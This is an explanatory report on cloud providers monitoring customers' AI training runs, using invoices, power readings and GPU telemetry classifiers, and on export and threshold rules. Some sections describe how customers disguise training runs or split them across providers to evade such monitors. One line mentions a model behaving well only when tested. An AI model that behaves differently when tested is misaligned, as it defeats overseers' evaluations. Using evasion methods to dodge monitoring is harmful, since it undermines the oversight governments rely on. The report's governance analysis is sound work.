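Compute and storage records that look harmless could together give a rough estimate of a model's size and the amount of data behind it, which laboratories often keep to themselves. A training run's total FLOP depends on the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with 300 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes the same total as one with 500 billion weights trained on 10.2 trillion. A rival that knew only the total couldn't tell these apart. But laboratories save copies of a model as it trains, and the storage they use appears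 on the bill. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the smaller model takes up at least 600 gigabytes and a copy of the larger one at least 1,000.

A rival that knows the timing of a training run can better guess when a new model will come out, and may bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. Long interruptions suggest technical trouble. A shift of chips from training to inference may mean that the laboratory has finished a model or that demand for its products has jumped.

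Hardware readings can show how good a laboratory's engineers are. If one laboratory gets 60% of peak speed out of its chips and another gets 40%, the first can do 50% more training for the same rent. A rival that saw the 60% figure wouldn't know how to reproduce it, but would know it was possible and that its own engineers should keep trying.

Customers sometimes give information away by accident. AWS's definition of content excludes the names and tags that customers attach to their machines, and AWS advises customers not to put anything confidential in them. If a laboratory named a cluster after an unreleased model, the main confidentiality promise would not cover that name.

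These dangers are arguably small, because Anthropic's prospectus already shows how much computing it has agreed to buy and from whom, and a government might ask for only one figure per run. A rival would learn far less from a single total reported after the run than from readings taken every second during it. The risk therefore depends on how detailed the measurements are, how quickly the provider reports them and who receives them. A provider that competes with its customer already has the basic figures, so a monitoring promise adds to the customer's risk mainly by giving the provider a reason to measure more closely and by creating copies of the data outside the provider. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) adds that the operator of hardware built to monitor large AI projects could also use it for unreasonable surveillance of people doing legitimate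 work.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had promised not to look at a customer's data, but in 2025 it had to decide whether that customer was breaking its terms. The case involved stored recordings and AI services rather than AI training. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Several of the Guardian's sources said that a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands held an enormous collection of intercepted phone calls, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

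Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. These were specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

Smith said that Microsoft never accessed the ministry's content during the review. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes him as saying that the review focused on "Microsoft's own business records", including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which Smith said supported "elements of" the Guardian's report. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025)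 makes a stronger claim, that the review found Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

If Smith's account is right, a provider can investigate a customer and cut off services without reading the customer's content. Customers cannot verify his account, although the records he describes would have been enough to confirm where the ministry stored data and which services it bought.

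They would probably not have been enough to reveal the surveillance. A storage bill looks much the same whether the files hold intercepted calls or payroll records. Microsoft presumably had the billing data all along, but it opened this review only after journalists, with help from intelligence sources, told it what to look for. According to AP, it and the Guardian had reported earlier in the year on the ministry's use of Azure in the war in Gaza.

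A provider can see the size of a very large training run in its own records, but the model's purpose, like the contents of the recordings, is harder to see. A provider may therefore be able to find dangerous runs by itself if a government defines danger by size, but it may need a tip from outside, as Microsoft did, if the definition depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

The review also took time, with 50 days passing between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement. That is more than half the length of a 90-day training run. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to the Guardian's report as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army responded to the paper's request for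 comment. Microsoft could end its own service, but it couldn't stop the customer from moving the work to a competitor.

Smith's statement also shows that a provider can keep a promise not to read a customer's content and still disclose facts about the customer's usage. By his account, Microsoft did not open the ministry's files, but he said publicly that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and bought AI services. Whether the disclosure broke a promise depends on the ministry's contract, which may have allowed it, and on whether the ministry agreed. A laboratory that read the statement could reasonably conclude that Microsoft will protect a customer's files but may speak publicly about the customer's usage if it suspects a serious breach.

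In June 2026, after the review, Microsoft announced stricter human rights controls and closer checks on security customers worldwide. It also promised new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026). *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל* (פיאלקוב, 2026) likewise reports tighter oversight of defence contracts. Similar reporting channels could help a provider that promised to detect dangerous training, since an engineer who works with a laboratory every day may know what its model is for when the usage records don't show it. But the engineer may have learned this in confidence, so the laboratory would have to worry about what the provider's staff report as well as what its instruments measure.

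## Detecting a training run without opening it

Without reading customer content, a provider can roughly estimate a job's size from its invoices and get clues from physical readings of the machines about whether the job is training or inference. Monitoring training requires both, because a chatbot with millions of users can occupy as many chips as the training run a government wants to hear about.

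### Size from the invoice

Suppose a customer plans a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a size that has served as a legal threshold for reporting. It rents 25,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its engineers achieve about 40% of that speed. The run then lasts

$$\frac{10^{26}}{25{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 117\ \text{days}$$

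The provider's invoice for this run shows about 70 million chip-hours but not the 40% utilisation. If the provider assumes that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, its estimate ranges from $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.25 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so it can't tell from the invoice alone whether the run crossed the threshold. The invoice also doesn't show which number format the customer used, which adds to the uncertainty because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

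In Egan and Heim's proposal, as described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue early warnings at set fractions of the threshold. To avoid missing any run above the threshold at 16-bit speeds, it would have to assume perfect utilisation and act at 28 million H100-hours instead of 70 million. But a customer with 100,000 of these chips uses 28 million chip-hours in 12 days, whatever it runs on them. The provider would therefore learn little from warnings about the largest customers and would still have to find out what their chips were doing.

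Chips could count their own operations, which would remove the need to estimate utilisation. The H100 already has counters that could do this, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they offer little protection against a customer determined to falsify their readings. Purpose-built meters would be more secure, but they don't yet exist even as working prototypes. The same survey gives one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

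### What a power meter shows

Training and inference use electricity in different patterns. In each step of a training run, the chips calculate the model's predictions, work out how to correct the weights, and exchange results before starting the next step. The power use of thousands of chips therefore rises and falls together.

Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, measured these swings at Microsoft Azure. They wanted to fit more servers into data centres with a fixed power supply, using a system they named POLCA. On a single server, power at the end of each training step fell to 75% of the chips' rated maximum for one model and to 20%, about what idle chips use, for another. In a large cloud provider's production clusters, training drew up to 97% of the available power, and its power draw could change by 37.5% of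 capacity within two seconds.

Power use in inference clusters peaked at 79% and changed by at most 9% within two seconds. When a chip processes a request, it draws a burst of power to read the prompt, then less power for longer while it generates the answer. Because requests arrive at different times, the bursts mostly even out across a cluster, and total demand rises and falls with the time of day.

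A provider can collect power data without accessing a customer's machines, because the equipment that manages a row of racks already reports the row's total power every two seconds. But Patel and colleagues compared clusters whose purpose they already knew, which is easier than identifying an unknown job. Ansari notes that other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can produce power readings similar to those of AI training, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power alone.

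Power is also only a rough guide to a run's size. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below the manufacturer's rating, and processing more training examples at once significantly changed their power use. With eight chips to a server, the 117-day run would draw about 26 megawatts at its peak. A provider would notice that much demand, but it would need other evidence to tell what caused it.

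### Nine readings a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a provider could identify training from physical readings. The test used nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software can take once a second without measurably slowing the job: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic into and out of the chip.

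They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and video rendering. Their software divides each recording into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 statistics for each one. These include measures of level, such as average power, and of rhythm, such as whether power rises and falls at regular intervals.

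A program called a random forest then classifies the window as containing training or not. It combines the results of 400 decision trees, each of which puts the window through a series of yes-or-no tests. Rahman and Tajdari built the forest from four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, then repeated this until every run had been in a test group.

The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the windows that contained training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed its accuracy. When the researchers left each chip model in turn out of the training data and tested the forest on it, accuracy exceeded 99% for every one, but these tests did not include disguised work.

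One reason to expect such results is that training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and so needs roughly three times as much energy. But the amount of work alone isn't enough to tell them apart. In another test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training setups had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range for training. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor also has to track how the readings change over time.

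The method is described as privacy-preserving because it needs no access to code, data or weights. The readings could still reveal secrets such as a model's approximate size. A provider would learn less if its software reported only "training" or "not training" and immediately deleted the readings.

### When the customer is hiding something

In April 2026, Ansari reported that software built on recordings from an MIT computing cluster had identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that nobody had systematically tested such software against customers deliberately trying to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. In 421 of their training runs, nearly half, they tried to make training look like something else.

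In each of five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training runs, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. They then tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of its training data, and it recognised 92.2% on average. For the hardest unseen disguises, its detection rate was between 43% and 87%.

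In those hardest tests, the evader had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Customers have good reason to want the monitoring software published, so they can check that it only classifies jobs, but evaders could then study it too. Rahman and Tajdari still release their classifier and invite others to attack it, because each new disguise can be used to improve it.

The experiments were also much smaller than the training runs that worry governments. No test used more than eight chips, whereas the run in the earlier example would fill more than 3,000 eight-chip servers. The researchers expect larger runs to remain easy to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much. This is plausible, since the researchers caught at least 99.6% of disguised training in the tests designed for several chips, but they have not tested it across many servers. The recordings were also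 short. They averaged less than three minutes per run, with 1,404 runs totalling about 65 hours.

For a cloud provider, the choice of ordinary workloads may be a bigger problem, because the tests left out inference for many simultaneous users and routine data processing, both of which are common in commercial data centres. The false-alarm rate in those data centres could be higher or lower than 3.06%. The tests also covered only Nvidia chips, while Google and Amazon rent out chips they designed themselves as well.

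The results assume that the readings are genuine, but a provider would have to prove this by other means, and it may not have the readings in the first place. Patel and colleagues found that when a customer rents a virtual machine with AI chips, the customer's system usually controls the chips. The provider can still query each chip from outside, but at most once every five seconds, and over unreliable connections. To get all nine readings every second, the provider might have to install software on the customer's machine. The customer would have to agree to this, and could then interfere with the software unless the hardware protected it.

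### More detailed measurements

Other researchers have tried to get more information from the chips. *Wave*, a research tool from 2026, uses detailed counts of a chip's internal operations to check whether a model running inference is as large or as small as its operator claims. Its published tests use claims that differ from the true size by a quarter. Rahman and Tajdari report an accuracy of 87–93% for *Wave*, but this isn't comparable with their own accuracy because the two methods test for different things.

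According to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting these counts adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours. A provider could hardly collect them continuously on a paying customer's workload. The counts would also reveal a model's rough size.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work. In one version, the inspector first fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later asks for a calculation that needs the data. If the data is no longer in the chip's own memory, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late, a delay that is easy to detect.

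These puzzles can show that a chip is busy or that something else is using its memory. They don't show that the work is training, because Monfared and colleagues tested them alongside models running inference. The researchers also haven't yet measured how often the method would give wrong answers. Three of their four tests run continuously, which uses extra power and slows the customer's work. The memory test has little effect on speed but occupies about three-quarters of an H100's memory. It might suit a government checking that chips a provider reports as idle are idle, but few customers would accept it on chips they were paying for.

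### Reinforcement learning and divided runs

All of these methods work best when training and inference are clearly different activities. Reinforcement learning, which laboratories now use heavily to improve a model's reasoning, combines them. The model writes many answers to a set of problems, a grading program or another model scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model then tries again with its new weights. The chips are doing inference while the model writes its answers, even though the overall job is training.

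Writing the attempts can take up most of the chip time. Suppose the model trains once on every token it writes. Writing a token usually takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the computation. But chips produce text slowly because they spend much of their time moving data from memory. If they reach 5% of peak speed while writing and 40% while learning, writing takes nearly three-quarters of the chip-hours.

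This affects both how a monitor classifies the job and how a provider estimates its size. A monitor that sees only a 30-second window may classify it as inference, which is correct for that window but misleading about the whole job. Overall utilisation in this example is about 15%, so a provider that assumed the usual 40% would overestimate the total computation almost threefold. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their training workloads, so their detection rates may not apply to it.

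Reinforcement learning probably makes training harder to distinguish from inference, but not impossible. Some chips still have to update the weights, and the chips that generate the model's attempts at tasks need regular copies of the new version. For a 300-billion-weight model, each copy is about 600 gigabytes, a transfer that a provider might notice on its network. Generating attempts also doesn't depend on when users are awake, so it may lack the daily rhythm that Patel and colleagues found in inference clusters. A provider would have a better chance of recognising the job if it studied the customer's whole cluster over several days, but it would also learn more about how the customer trains its models.

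A developer could also split a run among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, argue that this can probably be detected. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detection depends on each provider being able to classify the work on its own machines. Someone would presumably also have to combine the providers' records, so information about customers would leave the company they rent from.

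### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, not counting declared training, and 100 of them are undeclared training runs. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole jobs, the provider would catch about 99 of those runs, but it would also get false alarms on 3.06% of the other 9,900 jobs, or about 303. About three-quarters of its 402 alarms would be false.

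In general, if $b$ is the share of jobs that are undeclared training, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With $b = 0.01$, this figure, called precision, is about 25%. Precision was 97.39% in the researchers' test because more than half of their runs were training. A provider can't expect precision close to that if undeclared training is rare among its customers. Precision falls further if undeclared runs are even rarer or if customers disguise them well.

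| Undeclared runs in 10,000 jobs | Detection rate | Runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9% | 99 | 303 | 75% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 10 | 306 | 97% |
| 100, well disguised | 43% | 43 | 303 | 88% |

In the first case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.11% for nine in ten.

The published rates are for 30-second windows, so the rates per job could be very different. An inference job that runs for a day contains 2,880 windows, and a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 88 alarms. If a single alarm flagged a job, the provider would flag almost every long job. It could instead flag a job only when most of its windows look like training. The provider would then ignore occasional errors, but it would still flag an unusual inference job that resembles training all day.

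Checking only large jobs would reduce false alarms. If only 50 of the 9,900 other jobs were large enough to matter, and the provider ran the classifier only on large jobs, it would expect one or two false alarms instead of 303. This is probably the best reason to think monitoring could work without many errors. But many of those 50 jobs would be large inference services with many users, which the published tests left out.

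### What a provider does with an alarm

An alarm means only that a job looks like training. In the first example, about one job in 25 would trigger an alarm, and somebody would have to decide what to do about each alarm.

The provider could begin by asking the customer what it is running. Some standard contracts, such as AWS's, already let the provider request information about a customer's work. But a customer hiding a training run would probably claim to be running ordinary inference, just as an innocent customer would. If the provider instead reported every alarm to the government, it would name about 303 innocent customers along with the 99 it was looking for. Officials might pay less attention to later reports after finding that three in four were wrong.

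The provider could usually tell whether a flagged job was an undeclared training run by looking inside it, which is technically possible on an ordinary virtual machine. It would be more tempted to look if the government penalised it for missing a run, and it could use the alarm as an excuse. For every undeclared run it confirmed this way, it would also inspect the work of about three customers who had done nothing wrong, some of whom might be its competitors.

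The provider also has to choose how sensitive the classifier should be. Rahman and Tajdari say their software gives a probability, so its operator can set the threshold for an alarm. They expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting that catches every run and a provider to prefer one that bothers fewer legitimate customers. A lower threshold would strengthen the monitoring promise but create more occasions when the provider might want to break its confidentiality promise.

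More evidence from outside the job could reduce the pressure to open it. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, investigating only the jobs that both tests flagged would cut the 303 false alarms to about nine and still catch 98 of the 100 undeclared runs. In practice, the mistakes would probably be related. Chip readings and power readings both depend on how hard the chips are working, so a job that looks like training in the first will often look like training in the second.

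The provider could also rule out inspection in advance. Its contract might allow it to respond to an alarm by asking questions, keeping usage records for longer or suspending the job, but never by reading customer content. Customers would then know the worst that an alarm could lead to. When the outside evidence was inconclusive, though, the provider would have to either suspend a customer that might be innocent or let a possible training run continue.

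## When a large training run counts as dangerous, and what rules ask of providers

If the provider asks about an alarm and the customer admits that it is training a model, the provider knows that the job is training and roughly how large it is. It still doesn't know whether the finished model could do serious harm, which is what a government mainly wants to know. The same cluster could spend four months training a model that translates contracts or one that helps users break into power stations.

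Lawmakers have mostly used the size of a training run and the identity of the customer as proxies for danger. A provider can check both without opening the customer's files.

### The case for counting operations

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its main threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$.

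*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this approach. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they malfunction. A developer can calculate how much computation a model will use before training starts, but can't test it for dangerous abilities until it exists. Outsiders can check the amount of computation, and a high threshold affects few developers.

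Heim and Koessler want regulators to use total training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger. Regulators would base any further demands on the results of that examination. It's acceptable for such a threshold to catch some harmless models, since their developers would only have to do some paperwork and testing.

A threshold also helps providers by limiting their discretion. A provider that must report runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP has no reason to ask what a model is for, and a customer can work out in advance whether the provider will report its run.

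### What a threshold misses

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed compute threshold. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a level of performance that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to reach today would take $10^{25}$ in a little over two years.

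DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained a strong model with far less compute than the American threshold. According to the technical report for DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The run used about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a thirtieth of the $10^{26}$ threshold.

A regulator could compensate by repeatedly lowering the threshold, but each reduction would require the provider to measure and report on more customers whose work is harmless. Keeping the threshold fixed would protect confidentiality better, but fewer dangerous runs would exceed it as training methods improve.

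Fine-tuning is even harder to detect by the size of the run. It means training a finished model a little further on new data, usually to adapt it to a task, but a developer can also use it to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model with 300 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation would need roughly 126 hours, so 64 chips could finish in about two hours. A compute threshold low enough to include this job would also include a large part of a provider's ordinary AI business.

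Even if the total includes the computation used to train the original model, the provider may have no record of that computation. The customer may have downloaded the model from somebody else, and the provider's records begin when the customer rents the chips.

Specialised biology models raise a different difficulty, because a provider cannot tell from a FLOP count that the training data is biological. It has to know this to apply the threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which takes about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

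Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution against misuse. Including those genomes might have made the model more dangerous, but the run would have taken about as long on the same number of chips, so the provider would have had almost no chance of noticing from outside.

Chip-hours also don't show most of what makes one large model more dangerous than another, such as which behaviour the developer rewards during training, whether it plans to keep the model's safeguards, or whether the model has learned to behave well only when it is being tested. Some of these facts are in the customer's code and data. Others aren't recorded anywhere, because the developer discovers them only by testing the finished model, if at all. A provider that read everything on the machines would therefore break its confidentiality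 promise and might still fail to recognise a dangerous run.

A promise to monitor training runs above a stated size is easier to believe than a promise to monitor "dangerous" runs, but the narrower promise is also less useful to a government.

### American rules that lapsed or failed

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about models above its thresholds. It also required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, defined as machines in one data centre, joined by a fast network, that could together perform $10^{20}$ operations a second. About 101,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision would reach that threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, on his first day in office.

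The order also required the Commerce Department to write a rule for cloud companies, and the department proposed one in January 2024. American cloud infrastructure providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. If a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity, it would have had to report this to the department within 15 days.

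The identity check would have required information that providers mostly collect already. The reporting duty was less clear, because the proposed definition combined technical conditions with what a model might be able to do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating attacks. A provider might have had to ask the customer what the model was for. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump rescinded the order. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order, which he left in place, but Microsoft was still asking for a legal mandate in December 2026.

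California nearly imposed a duty that would have applied to domestic customers too. Its bill SB 1047 covered anyone operating a cluster of the size in Biden's order. Before letting a customer use enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's training promptly. The bill's main threshold for covered models was $10^{26}$ FLOP and a training cost above $100 million.

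The operator could have met most of these requirements with a questionnaire and its billing records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's next frontier AI law, SB 53, puts its duties on developers and has no equivalent of the cluster clause.

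The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced models that developers keep private. A cloud provider could be liable for helping a customer send such weights abroad without a licence. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The provider would have relied on the customer's answer rather than inspecting the workload. The government never enforced the framework and rescinded it in November 2026.

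### The rule of November 2026

The same document that ended the framework introduced the most important current rule for compute providers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the new rule is meant to close this route and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

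The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre supplying a large amount of computing power to certain companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) identifies these as companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

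"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this gives

$$989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758\ \text{chips}$$

The result is almost the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip's higher speed offsets their shorter length. A provider therefore doesn't need to know which format the customer uses, and utilisation doesn't matter either.

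The table compares this threshold with the others, assuming 16-bit numbers and, for the totals, 40% utilisation.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ FLOP, mainly biological data | Executive Order 14110 | 25,000 chips for just under 3 hours |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | EU AI Act | 25,000 chips for 12 days |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 | 25,000 chips for 117 days |
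| $10^{20}$ operations a second | Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 | About 101,000 chips in one cluster |
| 12,000,000 TPP | Section 744.24 | About 758 chips |

A customer with 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, but only about five months to match the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. The new threshold is low enough to affect a company trying to train a strong model cheaply, but it would also affect many companies that aren't trying to do this.

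The rule applies whether customers are training models or only running them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s, totalling 15.8 million TPP, to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The licence requirement applies because the total exceeds the threshold and the ultimate parent is Chinese, even if the subsidiary only uses a finished model to answer customers' questions. A rental of 700 chips would be under the threshold, provided the data centre had no other such customers.

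That proviso may need clarification. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to computing supplied to "companies" based in the listed countries, while Wiley refers to "an entity". If the total covers all such customers together, ten of them renting 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster also notes that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. It suggests that firms comment on how the government adds up the capacity.

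Checking a customer only at sign-up is not enough. If a data centre starts serving such companies after receiving its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips, needs a licence. A customer's status could presumably change while the machines stay the same, for example if a Chinese group bought the company during its contract. The rule also covers indirect access, so a provider that leases capacity to a reseller has to consider the reseller's customers.

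The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that the government also makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements. A provider that relied on the old interpretation may have to answer for contracts it believed were lawful.

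A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

To apply these tests, a provider needs to know who owns its customers and how many chips they rent, and much of that is in its contracts and invoices. It doesn't need to read code, data or weights. This is possible because the rule treats a customer's country as a sign of danger. An American, British or Emirati laboratory can train a model of any size without triggering it. The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it seems not to apply to a Chinese company renting chips that have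 never left the United States. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old view of cloud computing without entirely reversing it.

The licence requirement has one exception that depends on what the customer is doing. Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays, are exempt. To use this exception for a customer with 5,000 chips, a provider has to satisfy itself that the customer runs such a system. It could accept the customer's written assurance or study power and network readings, but neither would be as conclusive as inspecting the software.

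### Can a provider choose not to know?

American export law has long tried to stop exporters from benefiting from ignorance, which licence requirements that depend on knowledge seem to reward. It defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". In its guidance, the government tells exporters not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning where a product is going.

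Under the guidance, an exporter can generally rely on what a customer tells it, but has to inquire if there are warning signs, which the guidance calls red flags. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control.

Suppose a provider's new customer is a small company in Singapore that has no products, wants 2,000 H100s, and pays from a bank account in Shenzhen. If the provider rents out the chips without asking who owns the company, it would struggle to claim later that it didn't know.

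It seems unsettled how the test of wilful avoidance applies to a provider that encrypts all its customers' work so that the provider itself cannot read it. Such a provider has deliberately kept itself from knowing what its customers are doing, and its promise of confidentiality is credible for that reason.

There is a good argument that encryption of this kind is lawful. Ownership and the number of chips matter most under section 744.24, and encrypting a customer's memory hides neither. Under the guidance, companies also shouldn't block information that reaches them in the normal course of business, but providers don't normally receive the contents of a customer's memory. Protecting customers from theft is clearly a legitimate purpose, and a provider that offers everyone the same encryption is not singling out the customers it would rather not know about.

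The argument is weaker when the law depends on use. A provider relying on the recommender exception might have no way to check a doubtful claim. The same problem would arise with the bureau's May 2025 guidance, under which training a model for a Chinese company could require a licence if the parties knew the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If a provider saw red flags and only then moved the customer to encrypted machines, a prosecutor would have a fairly simple case for wilful avoidance.

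A careful provider could collect everything it can about a customer's identity, ownership and stated purpose, while making itself unable to read the customer's workloads. It would then have to decline customers whose answers it doubted, because it could not check their answers by inspecting their workloads.

### Microsoft's proposal

The November rule applies to a limited set of foreign customers, and Microsoft now wants broader checks. On 8 December 2026 it published a plan for AI legislation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. The plan also includes government testing of the most advanced models before release.

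Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that providers identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" and who ultimately controls the access. Providers would also check whether later activity indicates "compromise, evasion, or serious misuse". Governments would agree on minimum standards for verifying owners, monitoring customers, keeping records and sharing information. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) adds that providers would have to report questionable behaviour.

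Detecting the three kinds of later activity would require very different amounts of access. A compromised account often shows up in login records, for instance when somebody uses it from an unfamiliar country. A customer evading a size limit might have several accounts with the same owner or bank details. Whether something is serious misuse usually depends on what the customer is making. Business records may not reveal that without a tip from outside, as in the case of Unit 8200.

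On privacy, the paper's executive summary calls for "protected" information sharing between countries, but it doesn't limit what a provider may examine while looking for misuse or specify whether a provider could open a customer's work. A law could settle this by listing the records that providers must check. If it instead made providers responsible for finding "serious misuse" by any reasonable means, customers would have good reason to fear that their provider would look inside their work.

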